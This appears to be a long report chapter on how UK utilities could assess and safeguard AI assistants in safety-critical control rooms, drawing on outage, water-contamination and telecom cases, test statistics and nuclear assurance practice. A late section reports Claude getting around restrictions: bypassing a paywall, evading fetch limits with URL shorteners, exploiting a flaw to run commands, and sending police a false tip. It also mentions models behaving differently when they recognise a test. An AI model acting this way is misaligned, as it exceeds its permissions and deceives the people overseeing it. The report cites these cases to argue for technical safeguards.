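Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a National Grid substation in west London. A neighbouring transformer disconnected soon afterwards, and the whole substation lost supply. NESO, which investigated the fire, found that 71,655 customers lost power. Heathrow Airport closed because the outage affected some of its critical systems, and the closure disrupted more than 270,000 passengers' journeys. City AM's *Heathrow* reports that airlines put their losses at £80 million to £100 million.

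The fire began after the failure of a bushing, an insulated sleeve that carries a high-voltage conductor through a transformer's casing. An oil sample taken from the bushing in 2018 had shown moisture at a level that indicated "an imminent fault" under National Grid's own guidance. The company should have kept the transformer out of service until it had replaced the bushing or taken other action. Watt-Logic (2025), an energy blog, quotes NESO's finding that staff recorded the reading but did not take the required measures, and that later controls did not detect the omission.

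National Grid also missed scheduled maintenance in 2021 and then put it off repeatedly. A supplier's responsibility is hardly at issue, since the company had the warning in its own records. A better tool for reading oil samples might not have helped, because National Grid already had a result that indicated the right action. An AI model that flagged the same problem would have been useful only if somebody had the job of following it up.

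Ofgem (2025) opened an investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission on 2 July 2025, the day NESO published its final report. Ofgem is examining whether the company breached its statutory duty to maintain an "efficient, co-ordinated and economical" transmission system, or a licence condition that requires it to have the resources to run its business properly. Neither would be a safety offence. Ofgem's *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations* states that opening the case did not imply any finding against the company.

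The investigation was still open in March 2026, and there seems to have been no outcome by early December. Ofgem also had National Grid arrange an independent audit of equipment at 20 substations. The auditor, DNV, was broadly positive about how the company managed the condition of its equipment (Ofgem, *National Grid Electricity Transmission*). National Grid says it has reviewed its whole oil sampling process since the fire and improved its fire risk assessments. Heathrow told the BBC after NESO's report that it was considering legal action (*Heathrow considering legal action against National Grid over fire*).

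An earlier case suggests how the investigation might end. Ofgem (2026) announced that National Grid had agreed on 11 March 2026 to pay £20 million over failures at its Harker substation in Cumbria. Ofgem had investigated for four years under the same section of the Act and the same licence condition. New Power's *NGET agrees substation actions* reports that the company accepted failings in monitoring, maintenance and repair between 2016 and 2021, and that Ofgem found it had delayed the connection of new generators. Nobody had been hurt, but the payment was far larger than the fines for most rail deaths.

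NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, has resigned following questions about the organisation's culture and governance, and about its operational decisions during extreme temperatures in June. Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026) reported on 4 December that regulatory investigations were continuing. Nothing in the article indicates that AI played a part in them.

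### Camelford and the wrong tank

On 6 July 1988, a relief tanker driver delivered 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate to the Lowermoor water treatment works in Cornwall. The chemical is used in small doses to remove particles from water. Nobody was there to meet him. He had a key and rough directions to the tank, but he emptied his load into the wrong one, which held treated water on its way to customers.

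The contaminated water reached about 20,000 people in and around Camelford. Many reported sickness, rashes and mouth ulcers, and people have long disputed whether the water also caused lasting harm. South West Water Authority, the public body that ran the works, took more than two weeks to tell the public what had happened.

In 1991, the Crown Court at Exeter fined the authority £10,000, with £25,000 in costs, for supplying water likely to endanger public health. The delivery driver made the immediate mistake, but the authority had left an unfamiliar driver to find an inadequately marked tank at an unstaffed site. It also responded badly once customers complained. As at the Octel chemical plant, someone else made an error, but the operator controlled the place where it became dangerous.

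An AI supplier can also deliver the wrong product, such as an assistant loaded with another region's valve records. The comparison is loose, because a chemical in the wrong tank is easier to recognise than an incorrect record. Still, the water company could check a sample of the records before its controllers used them.

### Section 70 and the due-diligence defence

Today, the obvious charge would be under section 70 of the *Water Industry Act 1991*, which makes it an offence for a water company to supply water through its pipes that is unfit for human consumption. The prosecution does not have to prove that the company was careless. The company has a defence if it shows that it "took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence" to make sure that the water was fit to drink when it left its pipes, or that nobody drank it. It also has a defence if it had no reasonable grounds to suspect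 that anyone would drink it.

Section 70, like the general duties in the 1974 Act, requires the company to prove that it did enough, but the test is reasonable steps and diligence instead of gross disproportion. A company that relied on an AI model to adjust chemical doses would need evidence of how it had chosen and tested the model, what limits it had set and how it had monitored the water. Its supplier's assurances would form part of that evidence, but they would be unlikely to amount to "all due diligence" if the company had not checked them.

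Parliament has also extended the offence to other employers concerned in supplying the water, so a contractor working on the network can commit it. An integrator that ran a dosing system for a water company might be close enough to the supply to be covered. The case would be much weaker against a developer that had trained a general-purpose model and sold access to it.

### Brixham: a defect on someone else's land

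The most recent major case followed an outbreak around Brixham in Devon. In May 2024, South West Water found cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, in the water supply. Up to 39,000 people had to boil their water, some for nearly two months. Mitchell reports in *Court imposes record £1.8m fine on SWW for Brixham cryptosporidium outbreak* that the court heard of 537 probable or confirmed cases, with at least ten people in hospital.

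Investigators traced the parasite to farmland, where it had probably entered the mains through a damaged air valve covered in mud. They also found illegal connections between a private water supply and the public network. The farmer accepted a caution for the unauthorised connection and said he had not known it broke the rules.

South West Water pleaded guilty under section 70 on 4 March 2026. On 2 June, a district judge at Exeter Magistrates' Court fined it £1.853 million, plus £75,000 in costs and a £2,000 surcharge. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *South West Water fined a record £1.853 million for drinking water failures* (2026) describes the fine as a record for a drinking-water offence. The criminal case is over, but some residents have brought civil claims.

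The company argued in mitigation that it could not have prevented the outbreak, because the defects were on private land and nobody had told it about them. It also suggested that someone might have deliberately removed the valve chamber's lid. The judge was not persuaded and replied that "there was no visual inspection scheme in place", according to Totnes Today. He found a "systemic failure of governance" despite years of warnings from regulators.

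The company also said that regulators had recommended regular inspections but had not made them compulsory. According to Totnes Today, the judge placed its culpability at the lower end of the high category, partly because the industry had no established standard for inspecting the valves. An operator using an AI assistant today could also argue that there is no settled standard. On this evidence, that argument might reduce the fine, but it would not excuse having no checks at all.

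Brixham is only indirect evidence about reliance on AI companies, because it involved a landowner rather than a supplier. It is stronger evidence that a court will expect a water company to look for faults that other people have caused on its network. The record fine was about a twentieth of the £38 million or so that South West Water told the court the outbreak had already cost it, including £11 million in compensation.

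### The telecom security duties of 2021

Telecom law has the most detailed rules on suppliers. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* added duties to the *Communications Act 2003*. Providers of public networks and services must take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risk of a "security compromise" and to prepare for one. The term includes anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network, so it can cover a faulty software update as well as hacking.

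Under regulations that came into force in October 2022, a network provider must identify and reduce the risks that arise from its suppliers' actions and failures. Its contracts must require suppliers to take appropriate measures of their own and to disclose risks. It must also have a written plan for keeping the network running if a supplier stops providing its goods or services. A code of practice gives larger providers more specific technical guidance.

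These rules fit an AI supplier quite well, even though they were mainly a response to worries about equipment makers and foreign states. A telecom company that used a developer's model to change the settings of its mobile masts would have to plan for the model becoming unavailable and have a contract that required the developer to disclose relevant risks. A company that bought the model on standard online terms might find it difficult to get such a contract.

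On 6 December 2018, O2's mobile data service failed for most of a day, affecting up to 32 million users. Ericsson, which supplied part of the network, traced the fault to an expired certificate in its software. Operators in several other countries had installed the same software and were affected at the same time. Ofcom did not fine O2, but the current duties did not exist then, so this is weak evidence of how Ofcom would treat a similar failure now.

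In 2017, Ofcom fined KCOM, the main telephone company in Hull, £900,000 after its customers could not reach 999 for about four hours in December 2015. Floods had damaged a BT exchange in York. KCOM had believed it had more than one route for emergency calls, but all of them went through that exchange. KCOM could have discovered this dependence beforehand, even though it had no way to keep the water out of BT's building.

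### BT and the failure of 999

On 25 June 2023, BT's emergency call system failed for about ten and a half hours. BT answers 999 calls for every telephone company in the UK and passes them to the police, ambulance, fire and coastguard services. Nearly 14,000 calls from more than 12,000 people did not get through.

The cause was a mistake in a configuration file on one of BT's servers. When call handlers picked up a call, their systems restarted, which cut callers off or put them back in the queue. BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system failed because the instructions were poor and staff were unfamiliar with the process. Once the backup was working, it struggled to handle the number of calls.

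Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in July 2024, after a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling. It found that BT lacked adequate warning systems, had no proper procedure for assessing how serious the failure was, and had not prepared well enough to switch to the backup. Ofcom found no confirmed reports of serious harm to the public, but the fine was larger than any of the rail fines described earlier, including those for accidents that killed several people.

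BT ran the system that failed, so it could not blame a supplier. Customers of other telephone companies could not reach 999 either, but those companies could blame BT as their supplier, and Ofcom fined only BT. They had no alternative call-handling service, whereas KCOM could have arranged another route to the only service that existed.

An operator choosing an AI supplier is normally in a position more like KCOM's. It can buy a second product, keep the manual procedure or decline to use the model for work that cannot wait, and a regulator could reasonably ask why it had done none of these. That question may become harder to answer if several operators depend on the same developer. They could all lose the service at once, as the mobile operators using Ericsson's software did, and switching to a different integrator would not help if its product used the same model.

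## Can an operator assess a model it cannot see inside?

An operator can measure how often a model gives wrong answers to a well-defined question, but it cannot confirm that the error rate is very low. It also cannot establish why the model answers as it does, and the developer cannot fully explain this either. Test results go out of date when the developer changes the model. For the hypothetical water company, tests would be good enough to compare products and reject a bad one, but not to justify letting a repair crew open a main based only on the assistant's answer.

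### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose the water company wants evidence that its assistant is wrong less than once in every 1,000 times that a controller asks whether a main is isolated. Engineers put test questions to the assistant and compare each answer with the true state of the valves. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer to one question and n the number of questions. If the assistant gets every question right, the company can work out how large n has to be:

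1. The probability of a right answer to one question is 1 − p.
2. If the trials are independent, the probability of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, a model with an error rate of p or worse must have no more than a 5% chance of passing, so (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less.
4. Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives the smallest n that will do:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

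When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is about 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Engineers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

The last column assumes that an engineer needs ten minutes to establish the right answer to each question. At that pace, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take one person about three months, which a large water company could manage. Ruling out 1 in 10,000 would take one person about three years.

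A pass means that an assistant that missed the target would have passed no more than one time in 20, not that this assistant has a 95% chance of meeting the target. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, would still make at least one mistake in 2,995 trials, and so fail, about 26% of the time. The company could allow for one mistake by planning about 4,740 trials, or for two by planning about 6,300, but it would have to choose the number before it started. If the integrator corrects the product after a mistake, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier successes belong to a different product.

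Even a pass might not be very reassuring. If controllers ask 20 such questions a day, or 7,300 a year, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about seven wrong answers a year. Showing that a system meets the railway's target for the most serious failures, one per billion operating hours, would require about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

### Why open-ended language strains the calculation

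The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the questions controllers will ask. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy when controllers can type anything.

An assistant's errors are likely to cluster. One outdated procedure could cause it to answer every question about a particular type of valve incorrectly, no matter how the controller words the question. If engineers produce 3,000 questions by rewording 100 basic situations, they may in effect have run only 100 independent trials, which would rule out error rates above about 3% rather than above 0.1%. Repeating a question can show whether the answer stays the same, but it does not test a new situation.

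Representative trials are harder still, because nobody can list everything a water company's staff might type. Staff use abbreviations and local site names, they misspell words, and their earlier messages in a conversation can change the assistant's next answer. As they get used to the assistant, they may also start asking it questions they would once have taken to an engineer.

The most dangerous situations may hardly appear in a random sample. If 1 question in 500 comes during a major burst, a sample of 2,995 will contain about six of them, and six right answers rule out only error rates above about 39%. The company would need a separate test with at least 299 emergency questions to rule out error rates above 1 in 100. It would have to invent most of those questions and judge whether they were realistic.

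A similar problem affects ordinary questions. When the assistant clears a crew to start work, it is wrong only if the main is still under pressure. If nine in ten questions are about mains that are isolated, an assistant that always answered "yes" would be right 90% of the time. Only the trials where the right answer is "no" test whether the assistant would keep the crew safe.

The company must also decide what counts as an error. For example, an answer might describe one valve correctly but leave out a second pipe that feeds the same section. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear safety regulator, states that most AI applications lack a specification of how they should behave, and that the way they reach their outputs is opaque. It concludes that this makes hazards very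 difficult to analyse and limits what testing can achieve in practice.

A model may also respond differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies how neural networks work, discusses Anthropic's research on "evaluation awareness" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning signs that the model has recognised a test. This is probably a smaller problem for the water company than unrepresentative questions, because a routine query about a valve looks much the same in a test as in real use. It matters more when the engineers stage an emergency that reads like an exercise.

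Testing is much better at exposing a bad product than at proving that a product is good. If the assistant gives two wrong answers in the first 50 trials, the company can stop, because a product with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would do that badly only about 0.1% of the time. Engineers can also deliberately look for failures, using ambiguous site names or contradictory records. They cannot include the successes from these tests in the formula, because the questions are not a random sample of real use. But each failure they find is a specific danger the company can address.

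### What developers disclose

If an operator cannot assess a model through tests alone, it might hope to learn more from the company that trained the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the broadest measure of what developers make public. It is the third edition of an annual index from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

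The researchers defined 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either discloses adequately or does not. The indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and how people use it after release. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers used an AI agent to help gather the information and checked its findings by hand.

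The average score on the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score to date, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than the rest, which is mildly encouraging for operators.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Wan and colleagues describe the latest fall as a deterioration, but part of it may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example,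 disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Some of the missing information would not help a water company much. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, which includes size and architecture. Knowing these might not help a controller predict when a model will give a wrong answer about a valve.

The gaps in evaluation are more serious. Developers often publish results of tests on their models' abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they tend to give few details of their methods and too little information for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. An operator therefore cannot rely on a published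 score alone, even for a general ability such as following written instructions.

The index measures what companies tell the public, not how safe their models are. A large customer may be able to get more information under a confidentiality agreement. IBM's score of 95 is a reason to expect better answers from IBM, but the operator would still have to test the product.

### What the developer itself can see

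Full disclosure would not solve the problem, because developers do not fully understand how their own models work. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

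The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An operator may eventually benefit from these tools indirectly, through a developer's warnings or safeguards, but it would be unwise to base a safety argument on them now.

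Operators cannot see inside their human controllers' heads either, so they rely on training, examinations and supervision. In *Nelson*, the Court of Appeal accepted that a company might do enough in this way even when a worker made a mistake. The comparison with AI models is fair, and it shows that an operator can use something safely without a complete explanation of it.

But the methods that work for assessing people depend on long experience of how people fail. An engineer who can explain one isolation correctly can usually manage a similar one, and an unsure controller often hesitates or asks a colleague. A model can answer a difficult question correctly and get an easier one wrong in the same confident tone. A fault in a model can also affect every control room that uses it on the same day, not just one controller's shift.

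### How long does the evidence last?

A test result applies to the exact configuration the engineers tested. For the control-room assistant, that means the model version, the integrator's instructions, the documents it can search, its settings and any filters on its inputs and outputs. Changing any of these could change the assistant's answers. Replacing an outdated procedure in the documents should improve them, but the engineers would still have to check.

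Developers often let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the newest one. If an integrator chooses the second option, the water company gets each new version automatically, possibly without knowing it. A new version may be better on average but worse at reading valve records. The statistical evidence from the old version does not carry over, so the company would have to start its count of successful trials again.

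The operator can limit the work by keeping a set of questions with agreed answers and running them on both versions, so that engineers need to examine only the answers that differ. This catches a decline quickly, but the set becomes less useful over time because the integrator may adjust its product until it passes those questions. The result would then no longer show how the assistant would handle new ones.

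Developers retire old models, so a fixed version does not stay available forever. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. An offshore operator must normally submit a material revision of its safety case at least three months ahead. With 60 days' notice, it could lose the old model before the regulators had accepted the new one, and would need to be able to run the installation without either.

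**Rerouted requests.** The developer can also send different questions to different models. For example, Anthropic announced on 9 June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 was available for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The company had restricted an earlier model of the same class because it could hack computer systems.

The safeguards have a sensible purpose, but they make a model harder for an operator to assess. The service might mistake a water company's question about remote access to a pumping station for preparation for an attack, and send it to a weaker model that the company had hardly tested. If the service rerouted 2% of the company's questions, a test of 2,995 questions would include only about 60 answers from the weaker model. Even if all 60 were right, they would rule out only error rates of about 5%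 or more. The company would not know it had this problem without a record of which model gave each answer.

By November, Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. A gap of about five months between versions makes it hard to use one of the best sources of evidence, the questions controllers really ask. The water company could record every question while its controllers kept checking the valves independently, then compare the assistant's answers with what they found. These questions would be far more representative than invented ones. But at 20 questions a day, collecting 2,995 of them would take about five months, so a company that switched to each new release might never finish assessing one version before the next arrived.

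Operators can avoid some of this by using their own computers to run an open-weight model, whose numerical values anyone can download. The developer cannot change or withdraw a copy that the operator holds. But the operator must then secure the model and decide when to replace it, and does not automatically learn how it works. In the index, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all influential developers of open models, averaged only 30.

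Even if a model is frozen, the evidence about it eventually goes out of date because the network changes, as when crews replace valves or engineers rewrite procedures. For systems that keep learning while they operate, the NCC Group report says assurance would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe. The report considers this likely to be infeasible in most cases, so it generally assumes that training stops before a system goes into use. A model that its developer can replace overnight fits that assumption only if the operator controls when the replacement happens.

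### What operators and regulators know in practice

The best evidence of how British energy companies are handling these problems comes from Ofgem, though it consists mostly of discussions. Ofgem's AI Reg Lab invites a company to test a real or hypothetical use of AI against the rules with a panel of independent experts. In February 2026, an energy company and its partner brought to the lab a pilot of a generative AI system that would sort old equipment records and fill in missing information, sometimes with data it had generated itself.

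Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that participants thought engineers need to see what the system changed, why, and how reliable the change is likely to be. They wanted authoritative records kept clearly separate from the AI's inferences. They also raised questions about third-party cloud-based language models, including who tests their security and where the data goes.

The water company especially needs to keep records separate from inferences, because its controllers are supposed to check the assistant's answers against the valve records. If another AI system had filled gaps in those records with plausible guesses, the controllers would be checking one model's output against another's, and the check might be no more independent than the one that failed on the Cambrian line.

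A language model asked for its reasons can give a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A reference to the valve record the model used is more useful, because an engineer can check the record.

A second session, in July, considered AI that helps companies decide where to invest. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), published in August, participants concluded that nobody should rely on a recommendation for a major investment if they cannot explain or challenge it. A controller can challenge an answer about a valve by checking the valve, even without an explanation of the model, but there may be no equally simple check for a 20-year investment plan. The findings from both sessions are the participants' opinions, not Ofgem policy.

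Ofgem has also asked the whole industry how it gains confidence in AI. Its call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), which ran from 17 June to 12 August, lists problems that emerged from early conversations. Companies differ widely in how mature their methods are, and they don't share an understanding of how much evidence is enough. They have limited ways of monitoring AI in real time and find it difficult to fit AI into their existing safety arrangements. The lack of agreement on evidence is the most troubling of these problems for an operator that may have to prove it did enough.

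The call for input created no new requirements. Ofgem's accompanying page, *AI assurance in the energy sector*, said the responses would help Ofgem decide whether companies needed more guidance. The consultation on good practice guidance, *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, suggests that Ofgem thinks they do.

Whittaker lists examples of methods that companies already use, taken from their answers to HSE's survey of industrial AI: procurement reviews, controlled trials, testing, verification of a system's predictions, human review of high-risk decisions and regular audits. These methods are reasonable, but the list does not show how thoroughly the companies applied them or what they found.

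HSE has also studied the question for major-hazard sites such as chemical plants, where mistakes can be most destructive. Its project *Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications*, supported by the government's AI Security Institute, examined how AI interacts with safety at these sites. HSE mentions the research in its current statement on AI but gives no findings, and there appears to be no published report. In December 2025, HSE described a feasibility study on AI in the supply chains of net-zero technologies, with funding from the same institute. It is unclear whether this was the same project. For now, neither gives operators a usable method or number.

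### New York's inventory and the missing audit trails

New York's Public Service Commission has started with the more basic step of finding out what AI utilities have. On 17 September 2026, it ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that they must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The order warns that AI systems are susceptible to hallucinations, configuration errors, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness", among other weaknesses.

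New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). That distinction is missing from much of the British evidence. A utility may find it hard to tell which type a system uses if a vendor has added a language model to software the utility bought years ago.

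The first inventories were due in mid-November, and their contents seem to have had no press coverage by early December. The exercise is an audit of uses and procedures, and the commission will not test the models. The audit may therefore show which utilities have a process for assessing AI without showing whether the process works.

Many utilities may be unable to reconstruct what their AI systems have done. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quoted an expert who thought most utilities could not do this, or trace what information a system had used or why it had acted as it did. This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but it is consistent with Ofgem's finding that monitoring is limited. Wilden also reports that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use.

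Without an audit trail of questions, answers and model versions, an operator will find accidents hard to investigate. It also cannot collect trials from real use, notice that errors have become more common after an update, or find the other crews who received the same wrong answer. Keeping this record requires no access to the inside of the model. It is mostly ordinary software engineering, and the operator can insist on it before buying the product.

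### How the nuclear industry assesses smart instruments

The British nuclear industry has spent years assessing "smart" instruments that it buys but did not design. A smart instrument is a device, such as a pressure transmitter, that uses built-in software to process its readings. The manufacturer typically sells it to many industries and keeps the software secret for commercial reasons. A nuclear operator that wants to use one in a safety role has to justify that choice, even if the device has an excellent reputation in other industries.

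ONR expects the justification to rest on two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" concerns how well the manufacturer specified, designed, wrote and tested the software, compared with recognised standards. Assessors use EMPHASIS, the industry's structured set of questions, and compare the manufacturer's answers with its development records. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks that do not depend on the manufacturer's own work. They can include analysis of the finished code, extra tests of the device and a review of its performance in service.

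Devices that matter more to safety require more assessment work. If the assessors find a gap in the manufacturer's evidence, the operator must compensate with further work that specifically addresses it. Some manufacturers refuse to open their records, in which case the operator may have to buy a different device. It helps to combine tests with evidence of how the device was built because, as the trial numbers show, tests alone cannot practically confirm low failure rates. For a simple device, knowing how carefully the manufacturer built it provides the additional confidence.

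| Evidence | Smart instrument | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Narrow and written down | Open-ended unless the operator restricts it |
| How the supplier built it | Comparable with software safety standards | No equivalent standard for training a model |
| Examination of the inside | Assessors can analyse the code | Nobody can yet give a complete explanation |
| Tests by the buyer | Inputs are few and measurable | Inputs are unlimited, so results are weaker |
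| Record in service | Other users do much the same job | Other users mostly do different jobs |
| Version | The operator controls replacement | The developer may control replacement |

The nuclear industry's way of organising the work also suits AI models. A water company can ask a developer and an integrator for their records, run its own tests, do more work where an error could hurt someone, and refuse to buy from a supplier that will not answer. It can also write down one narrow job for the assistant and assess it only for that job. An assistant that answers only "isolated", "not isolated" or "cannot tell" for a valve chosen from a list can be assessed much more like a pressure transmitter than one that answers any question in free text.

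The technical evidence carries over much less well. An assessor can find a calculation error by reading a pressure transmitter's code, but the numerical values in a language model contain no line that an assessor could correct. Although a developer's good engineering practices make careless mistakes less likely in the surrounding software, they do not establish how the trained model will answer a particular controller.

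NCC Group therefore recommends that nuclear companies analyse the whole system, including the people who use it, before they focus on the AI component. It also notes that many proposed uses of AI in nuclear power are in design and maintenance, where verifying the output may be more feasible than during operation. Generative AI is likely to affect smart instruments too. NCC Group expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models, so an operator that never buys an AI assistant may still have to ask its instrument suppliers whether a language model wrote any of their software.

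## What would an operator have to do to have done enough?

The hypothetical water company would probably have done enough if a wrong answer from its assistant could hurt someone only when something independent of the model also failed. Nobody can yet show how reliable a general-purpose model is in a control room, so the company's argument for safety should depend on locks, sensors, procedures and people rather than on the model being right. Some of these safeguards give much stronger protection than others.

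### Why the argument should not rest on the model

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. An operator that cannot determine this probability needs to be able to tolerate the failure or have an independent, reliable system to deal with it.

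The regulators sort AI uses by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. Where a failure could be serious, it matters a lot whether someone has time to check the output. An engineer can spend weeks checking an AI-assisted design, but may have no time to check the adjustments an AI system continuously makes to a plant. There is enough time to check an AI's answer to a question about an isolated main, provided the crew waits for the result.

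Engineers already apply a similar rule to ordinary software. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, limits how much a company may rely on a control system that was not built to it. The company may not claim that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. To claim a lower rate, it must treat the control system as a safety system and meet the standard in full.

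IEC 61511, the related standard for process industries, has a similar limit for systems that are supposed to stop an accident once something else has gone wrong:

| Type of system | Lowest chance of failing when needed that a company may claim |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 1 in 10 |
| Safety integrity level 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Safety integrity level 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Safety integrity level 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
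| Safety integrity level 4 | 1 in 100,000 |

These are upper limits on a claim, and the company still needs evidence for the figure it uses. It can often justify 1 in 10 for a pump controller, because the device is simple and engineers know how similar controllers have failed. A general-purpose model has no comparable record, so the cautious approach is to give it no credit and assume it will be wrong when it matters. This probably underrates a good model, but it makes little difference to the water company if it was going to keep its independent checks anyway.

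An HSE scientist's example shows how easily a company can claim too much. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, assessed a self-driving factory vehicle by multiplying the yearly frequency of a navigation error by the chance that each safeguard fails:

- The navigation error happens once in 10 years.
- The vehicle's own AI fault detector fails 1 time in 10.
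- A person who can override the vehicle remotely fails 1 time in 10.
- A second AI system, with different sensors, fails 1 time in 100.
- A hard-wired emergency stop, which a person has to press, fails 1 time in 10.

The result is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and Chambers warns that companies cannot assume this. The fault detector might have learned from the same data as the navigation system and share its blind spots. The remote override and the emergency stop both depend on a person being alert.

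If the fault detector gives no protection and the two human safeguards count as one, the result is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate. If the second AI system was also not built to a safety standard, and the analysis could therefore assume a failure probability no lower than 1 in 10 for it, the result would be one collision in 1,000 years. The slides are a conceptual exercise and do not represent HSE policy.

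### Not using the model for the task

The most effective measure is not to use the model for the task. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the guidance jointly with partners in six other countries, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

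They also tell operators to check whether an established tool would do the job before considering AI. The nuclear regulators similarly favour the simplest suitable technology, because engineers can analyse more of the ways it might fail. The water company could answer the isolation question without a language model by giving its controllers a plain database showing each valve's position and when someone last confirmed it.

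A ban can fail because people do not recognise that a decision affects safety. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. Nobody had asked the AI about reactor safety, but the turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which causes more reactor shutdowns and extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. Staff may also ignore a ban, or a vendor may add a model to software they already use.

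A ban can also be the wrong choice. The regulators give the example of an AI-controlled machine that handles hazardous material inside a sealed glove box. The AI might pose a negligible risk of damaging the box while substantially reducing workers' radiation dose.

### Keeping the model from issuing commands

If the company does use a model, it can give the model information about the network but no means of controlling the network. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system, preferably by one-way transfer, without giving it lasting access back in. CISA also notes that language models usually run on business networks, while older predictive models are more common close to the equipment.

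Separating the model from the controls prevents it from opening a valve, and prevents a hacker from using it to do so. It does not prevent a person from acting on a wrong answer. In the hypothetical accident, the technician was hurt even though the assistant did not operate a valve. The separation can also weaken over time if engineers add a connection for convenience and nobody removes it.

Recent evidence suggests that it would be a mistake to save money by leaving the connection in place and instructing the model not to use it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted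 a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

In one case, without any human authorisation, Claude requested a token to query a dashboard of Georgia vote counts that is normally available for a fee, as Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*. In another, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

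Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in the cases it has found. They happened during evaluations and internal use, and they don't show how often a model in a control room would do something similar. But Claude got around some restrictions that were technical, and an instruction not to operate valves is a weaker barrier than a technical restriction. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removed the means of doing harm instead of relying on a better instruction.

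### Independent protection

An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action until a condition is met. The water company could fit an access chamber with a lock that releases only when a pressure sensor shows that the main is empty. The lock would protect the crew even if the model, the controller and the crew's supervisor all mistakenly treated the main as isolated.

The main weakness is a hidden connection between the lock and the assistant. If both take their readings from the same database, one wrong entry can defeat both, much as a single part of the software defeated the signallers' check on the Cambrian line. The lock's sensor should therefore be on the pipe itself and wired directly to the lock.

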